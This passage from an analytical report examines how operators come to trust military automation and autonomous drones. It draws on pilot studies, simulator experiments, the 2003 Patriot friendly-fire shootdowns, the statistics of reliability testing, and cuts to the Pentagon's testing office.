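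These findings usefully describe what the pilots believed had persuaded them to trust the system, but they don't isolate the effect of each influence. All 15 pilots had worked on the system's development or testing. The sample was also small. If one pilot in ten held a particular objection, a random group of 15 would have about a one-in-five chance of including nobody who held it.

Later research studied ordinary squadron pilots. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed F-16 pilots in the first year of a longer project. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors* uses a survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots to test a standard model of how people come to accept technology. Pilots who found the system easier to use also tended to find it more useful, but the relationship was only of medium strength. Only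 about 12 per cent reported ever experiencing an activation, so most were judging a system that had never taken control of their aircraft. A drone operator might similarly have to judge a system before its first mission out of contact.

These findings all measure stated trust. How often pilots used the on-off switch would be a simple measure of reliance, but neither set of test-pilot findings includes it. The rescues provide some indirect evidence of reliance, because a pilot whom the system saved must have left it on. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* reports that the first F-16 the system saved was flying over Syria, and the ASASI slides list four confirmed saves.

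Lyons and colleagues also worried that pilots might trust the system too much. Those who believe it will always save them might fly more aggressively, and the arrows that help them anticipate a recovery could also help them fly closer to the limit.

The parallel with a drone is limited. The pilot is out of the loop for only a few seconds, and the system has one simple job that does not require anyone to judge whether a target is legitimate. Pilots also feel every false alarm and complain about it, which is how the developers knew what to fix. If a drone out of contact attacks the wrong truck, its operator may never find out, so the same kind of error could leave the operator's trust unchanged.

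### Pilots directing uncrewed aircraft

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) reports an experiment by the simulator company CAE that measured both stated trust and reliance. Twenty-eight people sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four simulated uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. Half were military pilots with an average of about 1,600 flight hours, and the rest had little or no flying experience.

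Each participant flew four missions of up to 15 minutes, each with five possible targets, some of them decoys. A tablet in the cockpit combined the drones' sensor data into a score for how likely each target was to be real. A score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could follow the recommendation or first check the data from individual drones. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right. The experimenters controlled whether the scores were accurate, and in two of the missions they also made some fishing boats hostile, which added another threat.

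Participants adjusted both their trust and their behaviour to the quality of the system's recommendations. They rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout each mission. The average was 3.82 in missions where the recommendations were good or started good, and 2.37 where they were bad or started bad. In the higher-trust missions, participants also followed the recommendations more often and were better at telling targets from decoys.

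The link between trust and behaviour was weaker. Participants' trust ratings during missions had no significant relationship with how often they followed the advice. Their answers to a questionnaire after each mission had a correlation of 0.48 with compliance, which accounts for about 23 per cent of the variation in compliance. This may overstate how much trust affects behaviour, because accurate advice would raise both trust and compliance. A military that asks its operators how much they trust a drone would learn only a little about how they will use it. Scielzo and Lin also tried to detect trust from participants' heart rates, but the simulator's metal shell blocked much of the signal, and the result is preliminary.

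The paper concludes that first impressions matter, because trust didn't change significantly when the accuracy of the advice changed partway through a mission. If so, an operator whose drone worked well early in a flight might keep trusting it after it reached the enemy's decoys. But the evidence is not clear-cut, because by the paper's description, the mission that started well had three good recommendations out of five and the one that started badly had two. The difference in trust could partly reflect the number of good recommendations, and not only their order. For two of the four missions, the paper's table and text also differ on when the advice was accurate.

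A bigger problem for applying the results to denied environments is that participants learned the correct answer after every decision and could check the drones' data whenever they wanted. Jamming would remove both sources of information, which probably kept participants' trust in line with the system's accuracy.

PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes another experiment, which tested whether one unreliable drone lowers an operator's trust in the others. Fighter pilots worked with reliable and unreliable drones. The unreliable one increased their mental workload, but Lyons, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they found no evidence that it lowered trust in similar machines. Lyons added that other researchers need to repeat the study.

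Whether pilots should keep trusting the other drones when one is unreliable depends on the cause. If one drone has a damaged camera, pilots are right to keep trusting the rest. But if all the drones run the same software and one attacks a decoy, the others will probably do the same, and pilots who trust them as much as before are trusting them too much. To respond properly, an operator needs to know why the drone failed, which is hard to find out when it is out of contact.

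Some researchers have also moved from simulators to real flights. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) is a case study of trust between people and an aircraft that can fly with or without a pilot. Real flight involves dangers that a simulator can't reproduce, but a case study provides weaker evidence of what causes trust to rise or fall.

### Who trusts a machine too readily

Questionnaires can't measure automation bias directly, because it shows in what people do. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; final version 2024), the largest experiment on automation bias in this report, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task in a national security setting. Some participants had advice from a human and others from an AI system, which the researchers described as either highly competent or less so. The experiment came closer to measuring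 reliance than a survey of attitudes would, but the participants were members of the public, not operators, and nobody would die if they answered wrongly.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI were slightly more likely to reject its help, while automation bias appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected the results.

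If the same pattern holds for soldiers, a brief introduction to a new drone could be worse than none, because it might lead sceptics to accept too much. The experiment doesn't prove this, because it compared people who already had different levels of knowledge rather than testing the same people before and after training. Those who choose to learn about AI may differ from others in many ways. Operators also learn about a specific machine, which may affect them differently from general knowledge about AI.

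Evidence on age is contradictory. The test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that younger pilots, who grew up with more automation, accepted it more easily. *Trusted Partners*, a 2021 CSET paper by Konaev, Huang and Chahal, cites a survey of 18,000 adults in which younger people also trusted AI more. In Scielzo and Lin's experiment, however, the military pilots scored higher than the novices on general willingness to trust technology, 3.96 against 3.58 out of 5, although they were 17 years older on average. Nearly all the older participants were pilots, so the experiment cannot show whether age or flying experience made the difference.

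The evidence on nationality is also mixed. In the same survey of 18,000 adults, 70 per cent of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent of Americans. Yet Konaev and colleagues also cite a study of attitudes to robots in which Americans were the most positive. A few of the 15 test pilots guessed that pilots from more conformist cultures would rely more on Auto-GCAS, but all 15 were born in the United States. General attitudes like these are a poor basis for predicting whether a particular crew will depend too much on a particular drone.

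### What the research leaves out

Konaev and colleagues suggest that defence researchers focused more on engineering features than on trust itself partly because trust is abstract and hard to measure. Much of the existing research was also about older automation that follows fixed rules, as Auto-GCAS does. They recommend more experiments under operational conditions and more work on how uncertainty affects trust.

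The two 2025 studies examined trust directly, but they don't establish that military priorities have changed since the CSET paper. CAE paid for Scielzo and Lin's experiment with its own money, and one of the experiment's aims was to help build displays that adjust to the pilot's level of trust, which is again an engineering feature. The Air Force's research on Auto-GCAS began years before the CSET paper, so direct studies of trust were never entirely missing.

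In a newer article on soldiers' attitudes to AI, *Trust but Verify: U.S. Troops, Artificial Intelligence, and an Uneasy Partnership*, Lushenko noted that nothing comparable to Schneider and Macdonald's survey existed for AI on the battlefield. Lushenko describes the article's results as the first experimental evidence of military attitudes to trust in human-machine teams, though they still measure stated trust.

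None of these studies tested people who had lost contact with a system while the stakes were high. The strike controllers answered questions about aircraft whose crews they could talk to. The F-16 pilots faced real danger, but they were in the aircraft and knew within seconds whether the system had worked. Scielzo and Lin's participants had a working link, and a mistake led only to a poor result in a simulator.

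The missing experiment wouldn't need much new equipment. Participants could study a drone's test record and decide whether to launch it, knowing that the link would probably fail. The experimenters would cut the link and withhold the result. Participants would then decide whether to act as though the attack had succeeded, for example by sending simulated troops past the target. Over many missions, researchers could compare how often people launched the drone with how often its performance justified launching it. Scielzo and Lin's simulator could probably do most of this with the tablet's data and the reports switched off. It couldn't make anyone feel responsible for real deaths, so researchers would still need to check the results against commanders' decisions in war.

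## What has happened when trust did not match the system?

Accidents provide some of the evidence that the experiments lack, because the people involved had little time and knew that a mistake could kill someone. The best-documented cases come from the invasion of Iraq in 2003, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several missile launchers. In semi-automatic mode its operators must approve each launch (in the loop), but in automatic mode the battery fires unless they stop it (on the loop).

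The crews sat close to their equipment, unlike the operator of a drone that has lost its link, but they had poor connections to the people who could have told them what was on their screens.

### The Tornado

The Tornado was descending into Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when the missile hit it, just before 3 a.m. on 23 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the official inquiry, which found several causes.

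The first was classification. Patriot's software compares an object's flight path and other features with stored criteria. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals, were very broad because they allowed for the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the known threat from Iraq. The software had not malfunctioned, but its rules were poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft.

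The next check was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a signal and a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The battery used an encrypted mode, and the Tornado did not reply. Most likely, the power supply to its IFF equipment had failed without setting off a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The inquiry found that the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure might have disabled both modes.

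The crew then had about one minute to decide. Their screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on how to spot false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have seemed reckless to them, because a real missile could have killed them.

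Poor communications had weakened these checks before the Tornado appeared. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery. The inquiry thought this might have made it harder to get the unencrypted codes. The crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly even without a working IFF. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the software was acting without its crew.

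A separate US investigation found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the British account, people decided to fire, so having a human in the loop did not prevent the accident. Almost all of the crew's evidence about the target came from the machine.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

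Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy system and fired a missile at the battery, but nobody was hurt. One F-16 pilot quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* was unapologetic, saying that Patriots had been locking on to friendly aircraft regularly. Pilots could come to trust the Patriot much less than its crews did, because mistaken locks threatened pilots' lives, while a crew might never learn that it had locked on to a friendly aircraft.

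After the Tornado was lost, batteries began keeping their launchers on standby, so the software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot, according to John Hawley (*Patriot Wars*, 2017). Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's research into operators' vigilance after the accidents.

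On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back from Baghdad when Patriot reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The new safeguard depended on the director knowing which mode the batteries were in. In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either didn't know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and the missile killed the pilot of one of the jets.

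Better use of the available information might have prevented this. An E-3 radar aircraft had tracked both jets and reported them as friendly, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy. Patriot was also tracking them, but it did not match its tracks to the E-3's and listed the jets as unknown. The operator gave the order without examining the track information. A working connection is not enough if the software fails to combine the data or the operator doesn't look at it.

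The sources disagree about what Patriot had detected. CNA says that the system misclassified the leading jet as a missile. Hawley says that radar interference created a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor's own seeker then found the jet. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains how interference could create such a track. When Patriot radars close to each other followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks.

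The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the official summary, two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident. If two sensors each raise a false alarm 1 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong at once only 0.01 per cent of the time. But identical radars running the same software can make the same mistake, so their agreement may add very little evidence. If interference between the radars caused the false track, the fault may even have produced the second battery's report.

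The official summary also says that the command centre ordered the launch, which is hard to reconcile with Hawley's account, in which the director never meant the order as permission to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers that recommendation hindsight bias, and Central Command eventually said that no disciplinary action was warranted.

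### Where the trust came from

Patriot's record against missiles gave its crews good reason to trust it. A Defense Science Board task force (2005) judged that eight of Patriot's nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles succeeded and that the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, an error rate of about 0.005 per cent. Yet two of the 11 times it fired, or 18 per cent, were at friendly aircraft, because aircraft far outnumbered missiles. Crews who knew only about Patriot's success against missiles would have trusted its alarms too much.

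The Army had encouraged this confidence. Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit by mistake. Early studies found the mode unsuitable against aircraft because its rules could not handle ambiguous cases reliably. But after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army grew complacent and then reduced its operators' experience and training. Hawley had warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper and so has an interest in showing the warning was right, but the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

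The Patriot crews deferred to the machine because the Army had taught them to, so the Army was as responsible for the overtrust as they were. The Army also had reason to know better. *Machine Failing* reports that testing had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operators' training.

Even a well-trained crew can't allow for a weakness that nobody has told them about. Near the end of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot system failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error in the software made its tracking less precise the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but hadn't made it a priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long.

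Sources disagree about how much a better crew could have done in 2003. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, while *Machine Failing* doubts that even experienced operators could have reduced the risk much, given how little time and information they had. The British finding about waiting supports the Defense Science Board's view in the Tornado case, though a crew that always waited would eventually let a real missile through.

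People also made deadly mistakes that year when no automation chose the target. On the day the Tornado was lost, American A-10 pilots attacked a group of US Marines at Nasiriyah after being told that no friendly forces were in the area. According to CNA, the attack killed at least 10 Marines, more than three times as many people as Patriot killed in both shootdowns. Friendly fire accounted for 19 of the 109 US casualties in that phase of the war. One cause of both the Nasiriyah attack and the Patriot shootdowns was that the people firing did not know where their own forces were.

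### What the military changed

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force immediately went to the other extreme and barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

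The British inquiry concentrated on identification. It led to recommendations for a cockpit warning whenever a Tornado's IFF failed and for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, to catch faults that appeared after the ground crew's inspection. The Defense Science Board wanted the US military to repair the encrypted IFF mode, which had also performed badly in training exercises, and to create safe corridors for returning aircraft.

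The Army increased oversight of decisions to fire. It also began training operators on incidents like those of 2003 and showing them how to question the system's classifications. Hawley considers the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong perhaps the most important change. But by 2017 training was not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its official mode.

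### The drones left behind

From 2014, the US Army paired RQ-7 Shadow reconnaissance drones with Apache attack helicopters so that the drones could scout ahead and mark targets. Some units then left their Shadows behind when they went to war. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, quotes one company commander as saying that they had "more reliable and lethal" reconnaissance aircraft where they were going. The decision may therefore not have been a case of undertrust, although it looks like one at first.

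The drone's limitations support the commander. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle. Its controls were poorly integrated into the Apache's cockpit, so using it distracted crews who were already busy. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units, which used the drone for the simpler job of watching an area, saw it as a "valued asset", while aviation units saw it as "just a liability". Well-calibrated trust should vary in this way when a machine suits one task and not another.

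General hostility to drones explains the units' choice less convincingly, because a brigade in Iraq had teamed Apaches with other drones in 2006, and its commander said that this raised mission success from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent. Steckler does blame Army culture, but for choosing a familiar drone and treating it as an accessory to the helicopter. To call the units' choice undertrust, we would need evidence that missions went better with a Shadow than without one, and the paper gives none. It also can't prove that the choice was right every time, because its account rests on interviews and Steckler's own service.

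The Army as an institution probably misjudged the Shadow, if anyone did. It continued the programme for more than a decade, and in 2024 it was still publishing papers that praised the pairing, months after announcing that it would end. Steckler says that officers had few ways to report problems and were rewarded for reporting success. Leaders who relied on those reports would have had more confidence in the drone than the crews who flew with it did.

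A warship captain postponed an AI software update during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024. A defence official told Steckler that the captain was unsure about using the system in combat. The update might have improved the ship's defences, but a captain under fire had good reason to keep using software the crew already knew.

### More recent accidents

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely. Fabey reports in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that Central Command called it an apparent case of friendly fire and was investigating. The accident resembles those of 2003, but that alone doesn't establish that the crew relied too much on automation.

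A strike on a school in Minab during the 2026 war with Iran killed more than 175 children and teachers, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It led to a formal investigation, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by late November 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting software used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

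If the officials are right, the strike is an example of overtrust in software that helped people choose targets, not in a machine out of contact. People could have checked the target again before the attack, which they could not do with a weapon that set off with an outdated target list and then lost its link.

### What accident records leave out

Two shootdowns are too few to give a reliable error rate. They amount to one for every 20,500 sorties, but allowing only for chance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 5,700 to one in 170,000. The rate would also differ in a war with more missiles or fewer friendly aircraft.

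The number of accidents also depends on how many errors people catch:

accidents = false alarms × share that nobody stops

Two shootdowns could mean that crews stopped neither of two false alarms, or that they stopped 18 of 20. In the second case, the same system unsupervised would have shot down ten times as many friendly aircraft. The share of errors that operators catch can't be calculated from a count of accidents, and it also determines how much the launch threshold rises when a link fails.

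Some evidence suggests that people did stop false alarms. The Register (2004) quotes an account of a near miss in which a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, burst in on a crew, shouting "Don't shoot!" A report in the AI Incident Database describes operators in 2003 seeing false targets that the system had labelled as incoming missiles. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in 1991. None of these sources gives a total for such cases, and a drone out of contact has no technician nearby to intervene.

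Investigators can't always establish the cause of an accident, even with plenty of evidence. The British inquiry had the Tornado's wreckage, its data recorder and witnesses from both countries, but the Defense Science Board said there was often too little data to determine exactly what had gone wrong in the Patriot incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that engineers can at least trace the fixed rules in older systems such as Patriot, whereas models that learn from data are much harder to explain. A drone that destroys itself after losing its link may leave no recording or witnesses.

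Investigators' findings also depend on where they look. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while using the Aegis defence system. *Machine Failing* notes that the 153-page official report mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis. Its readers would learn far more about the crew's mistakes than about the design of the displays the crew was using.

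Undertrust leaves even less of a record. A military usually investigates when it shoots down its own aircraft, but it has no routine reason to investigate when a unit leaves its drones in storage, and nobody counts the ambushes those drones might have detected.

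## How much testing would justify relying on a system that cannot be recalled?

Accident records show how a system failed, but seldom how often it worked. Testers know both because they count every trial. It can take hundreds or thousands of trials to show that a machine is reliable enough to send out of contact.

### The number of trials

Suppose a drone's reliability, the chance that it acts correctly on any one mission, is p. Then

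chance of n successes in a row = pⁿ

A drone that is only 90 per cent reliable has a 35 per cent chance of ten successes in a row, so ten good flights are weak evidence that it is any better than that. Testers usually want a run so long that a machine below the required standard would have at most a 5 per cent chance of achieving it. This is called 95 per cent confidence. Setting pⁿ at 0.05 or less and solving for n gives

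n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 95 per cent reliability, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513, or 58.4, so the testers need 59 flights without a failure. If they allow one failure, they have to add the chance of exactly one:

pⁿ + n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

| Reliability to show | Trials with no failures | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

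If no trial fails, the number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the acceptable failure rate, so a rate one-tenth as high requires about ten times as many trials.

Testers also have to choose their pass rule in advance. If they plan 59 flights but extend the test to 93 whenever they see one failure, a machine that is exactly 95 per cent reliable will pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5.

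Under the earlier launch model, an unsupervised machine would need to be about 95 or 99 per cent reliable, depending on how much harm a wrong attack would do. Showing this would take roughly 59 or 299 trials without a failure. For a $6,000 drone that destroys itself on each flight, 299 trials would cost about $1.8 million in drones, which a large military can afford. At ten flights a day, 2,995 trials would take about ten months.

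Public demonstrations are far smaller than this. DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026) describes a test in which an uncrewed YFQ-42A jet fired an air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert. Anduril's rival aircraft had a similar test in July, and a validation event is due in December. A live shot is a useful check that the aircraft and missile work together, but one success in one trial supports a reliability claim of only 5 per cent.

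A strict test also rejects some good machines. One that is 99 per cent reliable has only a 55 per cent chance of completing 59 flights without a failure, so a military that allowed no failures would reject it nearly half the time. Allowing one or two failures makes this less likely but lengthens the test.

### When the calculation fails

A trial has to include situations where the system could make the error being tested for. A drone that flies at a lone tank on an empty range can't attack the wrong vehicle. To show that its software would wrongly attack fewer than one civilian truck in 1,000, testers would have to present it with 2,995 trucks without it attacking any. They could use recorded images, which are cheap, but 2,995 images of the same 20 trucks are closer to 20 trials than to 2,995.

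The same problem affects flights, because the formula assumes that trials are independent. Suppose testers fly 60 times, ten times in each of six kinds of weather, and the weather alone decides whether the drone succeeds. They have in effect run only six independent trials, and six successes support a claim of only 61 per cent reliability.

The formula also assumes that the software doesn't change. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites NASA's rule that engineers need to qualify a design only once if it stays the same. Updates can introduce new faults. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the THAAD missile-defence system, which began testing in 1995, was still failing tests after software upgrades in 2020.

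If engineers released a retrained version of a drone's recognition software every two weeks to keep up with new decoys, testers would need to fly about 21 flights a day to complete 299 before the next release. They could repeat only the tests that an update seems to affect, but retraining changes numbers throughout a model, so it is hard to know which behaviours have changed. Freezing the software keeps the old test results valid but leaves the drone exposed to the new decoys.

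When a system will face an enemy who adapts, its worst test result is often more informative than its average, because the enemy can make conditions in use differ from those in the tests. Suppose a drone always succeeds against nine kinds of jamming but only half the time against a tenth. If testers use all ten equally, its average success rate is 95 per cent. An enemy who discovers the weakness will use only the tenth kind, and the drone's success rate in battle will be 50 per cent.

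Testers may also never encounter a rare situation. If a dangerous situation arises on one mission in 1,000, there is a 74 per cent chance that it won't occur in 299 trials. Testers can stage it deliberately and run 59 or 299 trials of that situation alone, but only if they have thought of it.

Early results for the TFL-1 guidance module show how much reliability depends on conditions. Ten hits in the first ten launches support a claim of at least 74 per cent reliability, but only about half of another brigade's first 20 combat strikes succeeded. If the true rate had been 50 per cent all along, the chance of ten straight hits would have been about one in 1,000, so the early launches were probably easier.

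### What other evidence can add

A simulator can run thousands of missions overnight, including ones too dangerous or expensive to fly. It is useful for finding software faults and comparing versions. But its results apply to the simulated world. If its programmers left out the way a real jammer affects a camera's electronics, more runs won't reveal the mistake.

Testers therefore have to compare the simulator with real flights. Confirming a simulated reliability of 99.9 per cent directly would take the 2,995 flights that the simulator was supposed to replace. With fewer flights, testers can still check the things that determine success, such as how fast the position error grows or how far away the software first recognises a tank, because each flight provides many measurements of them. If these measurements match the simulator's, the simulated reliability is more believable, though the simulator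 could still be wrong about situations that no flight has covered.

Trials under live jamming expose a machine to effects that its designers may not have modelled. In late June 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, held a four-day trial in Alaska with five companies. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) reports that most of them had never before flown their systems outside a laboratory.

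Two of the companies brought long-range attack drones designed to fly for hours, navigate without GPS or an operator, and crash into a target they had learned to recognise. The companies were among four finalists from more than 100 applicants, The Spokesman-Review reports. According to Military Times' *Jammed and confused* (2025), AV's drone repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and hit a hill, while the drone from the start-up Dragoon flew past its target, crashed and caught fire. On the last day, Dragoon's drone recognised its target, an armoured personnel carrier.

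There were too few flights to show that these drones were reliable, but enough to show that they weren't ready. Jamming did not cause all the failures. Albon attributes some to immature technology, and Dragoon's drone also had engine trouble. DIU officials said that such results were normal for prototypes and that they wanted to see whether companies could return the next day with something better.

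A range can reproduce only the jamming that its equipment can generate. According to an official request for a new GPS jammer, copied on the website FedOps, current systems are limited in their ability to replicate a contested environment. At Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona, the U.S. Army can recreate the exact radio environment of an earlier test when a company returns with a repaired system, which is the best way to find out whether the repair worked. But if engineers keep adjusting a drone until it passes, they may have fitted it to that one environment, so a final test should use jamming they have not seen before.

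In red teaming, specialists try to make a system fail. They might paint a truck to look like a launcher, send false navigation signals or corrupt the training data. One success proves that a weakness exists, and the time it took gives some idea of how easily an enemy would find it. A red team that finds nothing may not have been clever enough. Red-team results also don't show how often the system would fail on ordinary missions, because the team chooses the hardest cases.

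Of these methods, only formal proof can cover every case, including untested ones. Engineers describe part of the software mathematically and prove that it always obeys a rule, such as never arming the warhead when the drone's estimated position is outside the approved area. Spoofing can make that estimate wrong, so the software can obey the rule and still attack a village outside the area. Engineers also cannot easily prove that a drone will never attack a civilian, because nobody can define a civilian exactly in terms of the pixels in an image. Proof works best for simple limits on what the machine does with its own measurements.

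Combat exposes a system to real jammers and a real enemy, and combat records can reveal what tests missed. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the Switchblade drone underperformed in Ukraine because its limited early testing had not prepared it for the jamming there. But the records are often incomplete, and crews may fly several versions of the software in the same month. A unit that flies only in good weather will report a misleadingly high success rate. Results from Ukraine may also be a poor guide to how a system would perform in a war over the Pacific.

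Officials can combine such evidence with new tests by counting it as a number of earlier successful trials. If they judge that simulations and flights with the previous version are together equivalent to 200 trials, 99 new flights without a failure would complete the 299 needed for 99 per cent reliability. The 200 is a judgement, however, and a manufacturer will usually favour a higher number than an independent tester would.

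### Finding somewhere to jam a drone

Most small American companies can't easily test against realistic jamming. In the United States, anyone who wants to interfere with GPS or communications signals needs approval under Pentagon rules and from the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission. The restrictions exist because jamming can spread beyond a test range and affect aircraft and emergency services. As a result, a company may first face a serious jammer while competing for a contract.

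In summer 2025, DIU set up the Range Strike Group to identify these obstacles and recommend which Pentagon offices should remove them. Albon reports that Trent Emeneker, who leads several of DIU's autonomy projects, wanted engineers to work alongside troops in field tests "all the time". Later that year, DIU and the Army's 11th Airborne Division held another event in Alaska, where soldiers and manufacturers tried out drones, counter-drone systems and electronic warfare (Roth, 2025, *11th Airborne Division Conducts Groundbreaking UAS Experimentation in Alaska*).

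Access has improved since then. In August 2026, the Army announced that it was opening four ranges in the United States to private companies and working with partners to open one abroad (U.S. Army, *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation*, 2026). Companies don't need an existing partnership with the government. One of the ranges, Camp Grayling in Michigan, offers jamming modelled on conditions in Ukraine (Military Times, *Army opens test ranges to private industry*, 2026). This should help companies find problems earlier, but independently judging whether the finished system works remains the job of a Pentagon office that has lost much of its staff.

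### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over inadequate weapons testing. The armed services run most tests themselves. The office oversees their plans and results, and reports to the defence secretary and Congress. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. In his memo, he said some of the office's functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, according to NavyCRF's *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*.

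Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) says the Pentagon's testing-oversight office fell from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, then recovered to 45 by September 2025. Counts of the earlier workforce vary. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, GAO, lists posts by department that add up to 89 civilians. GAO's figures also show that by January 2026 the air department had fallen from 14 posts to 6, and the land department from 19 to 5.

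The loss of expertise matters more here than the totals. The office's remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, sometimes in fields they didn't know well. Military Times says they pointed to gaps in electronic warfare. Someone who doesn't understand jamming can check that a drone completed its 59 flights but may not notice that the jammer was too weak or too predictable. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

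The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025. This drop exaggerates the effect of the cuts, because some of the programmes removed from oversight had finished testing, merged or ended. The gap in oversight is clearer in the "middle tier", a fast route for buying new weapons, where the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes in February 2026. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid realistic tests.

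GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented faults, but it found no confirmed case. Such a case might take years to appear, and less oversight makes it harder to find. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might reduce the quality of the office's second opinions without affecting safety. That is plausible for familiar weapons, which the services know how to test. It is less reassuring for a machine that will choose targets while out of contact, because there is little experience of testing one and the commander will have only the test record to rely on.

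Outsiders can also see less of that record. By the end of July 2026, the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter to Hegseth from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says that readers now need a Pentagon identity card to read them. A defence official said the reports were removed because adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from them.

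The concern is reasonable, since an enemy could learn what to build from a report that a drone fails against a particular kind of jamming. But some of the reports had been public for years, so foreign governments probably have copies. POGO, a group that campaigns for government accountability, has posted its own copies. Critics see the removal as part of a wider effort to avoid oversight.

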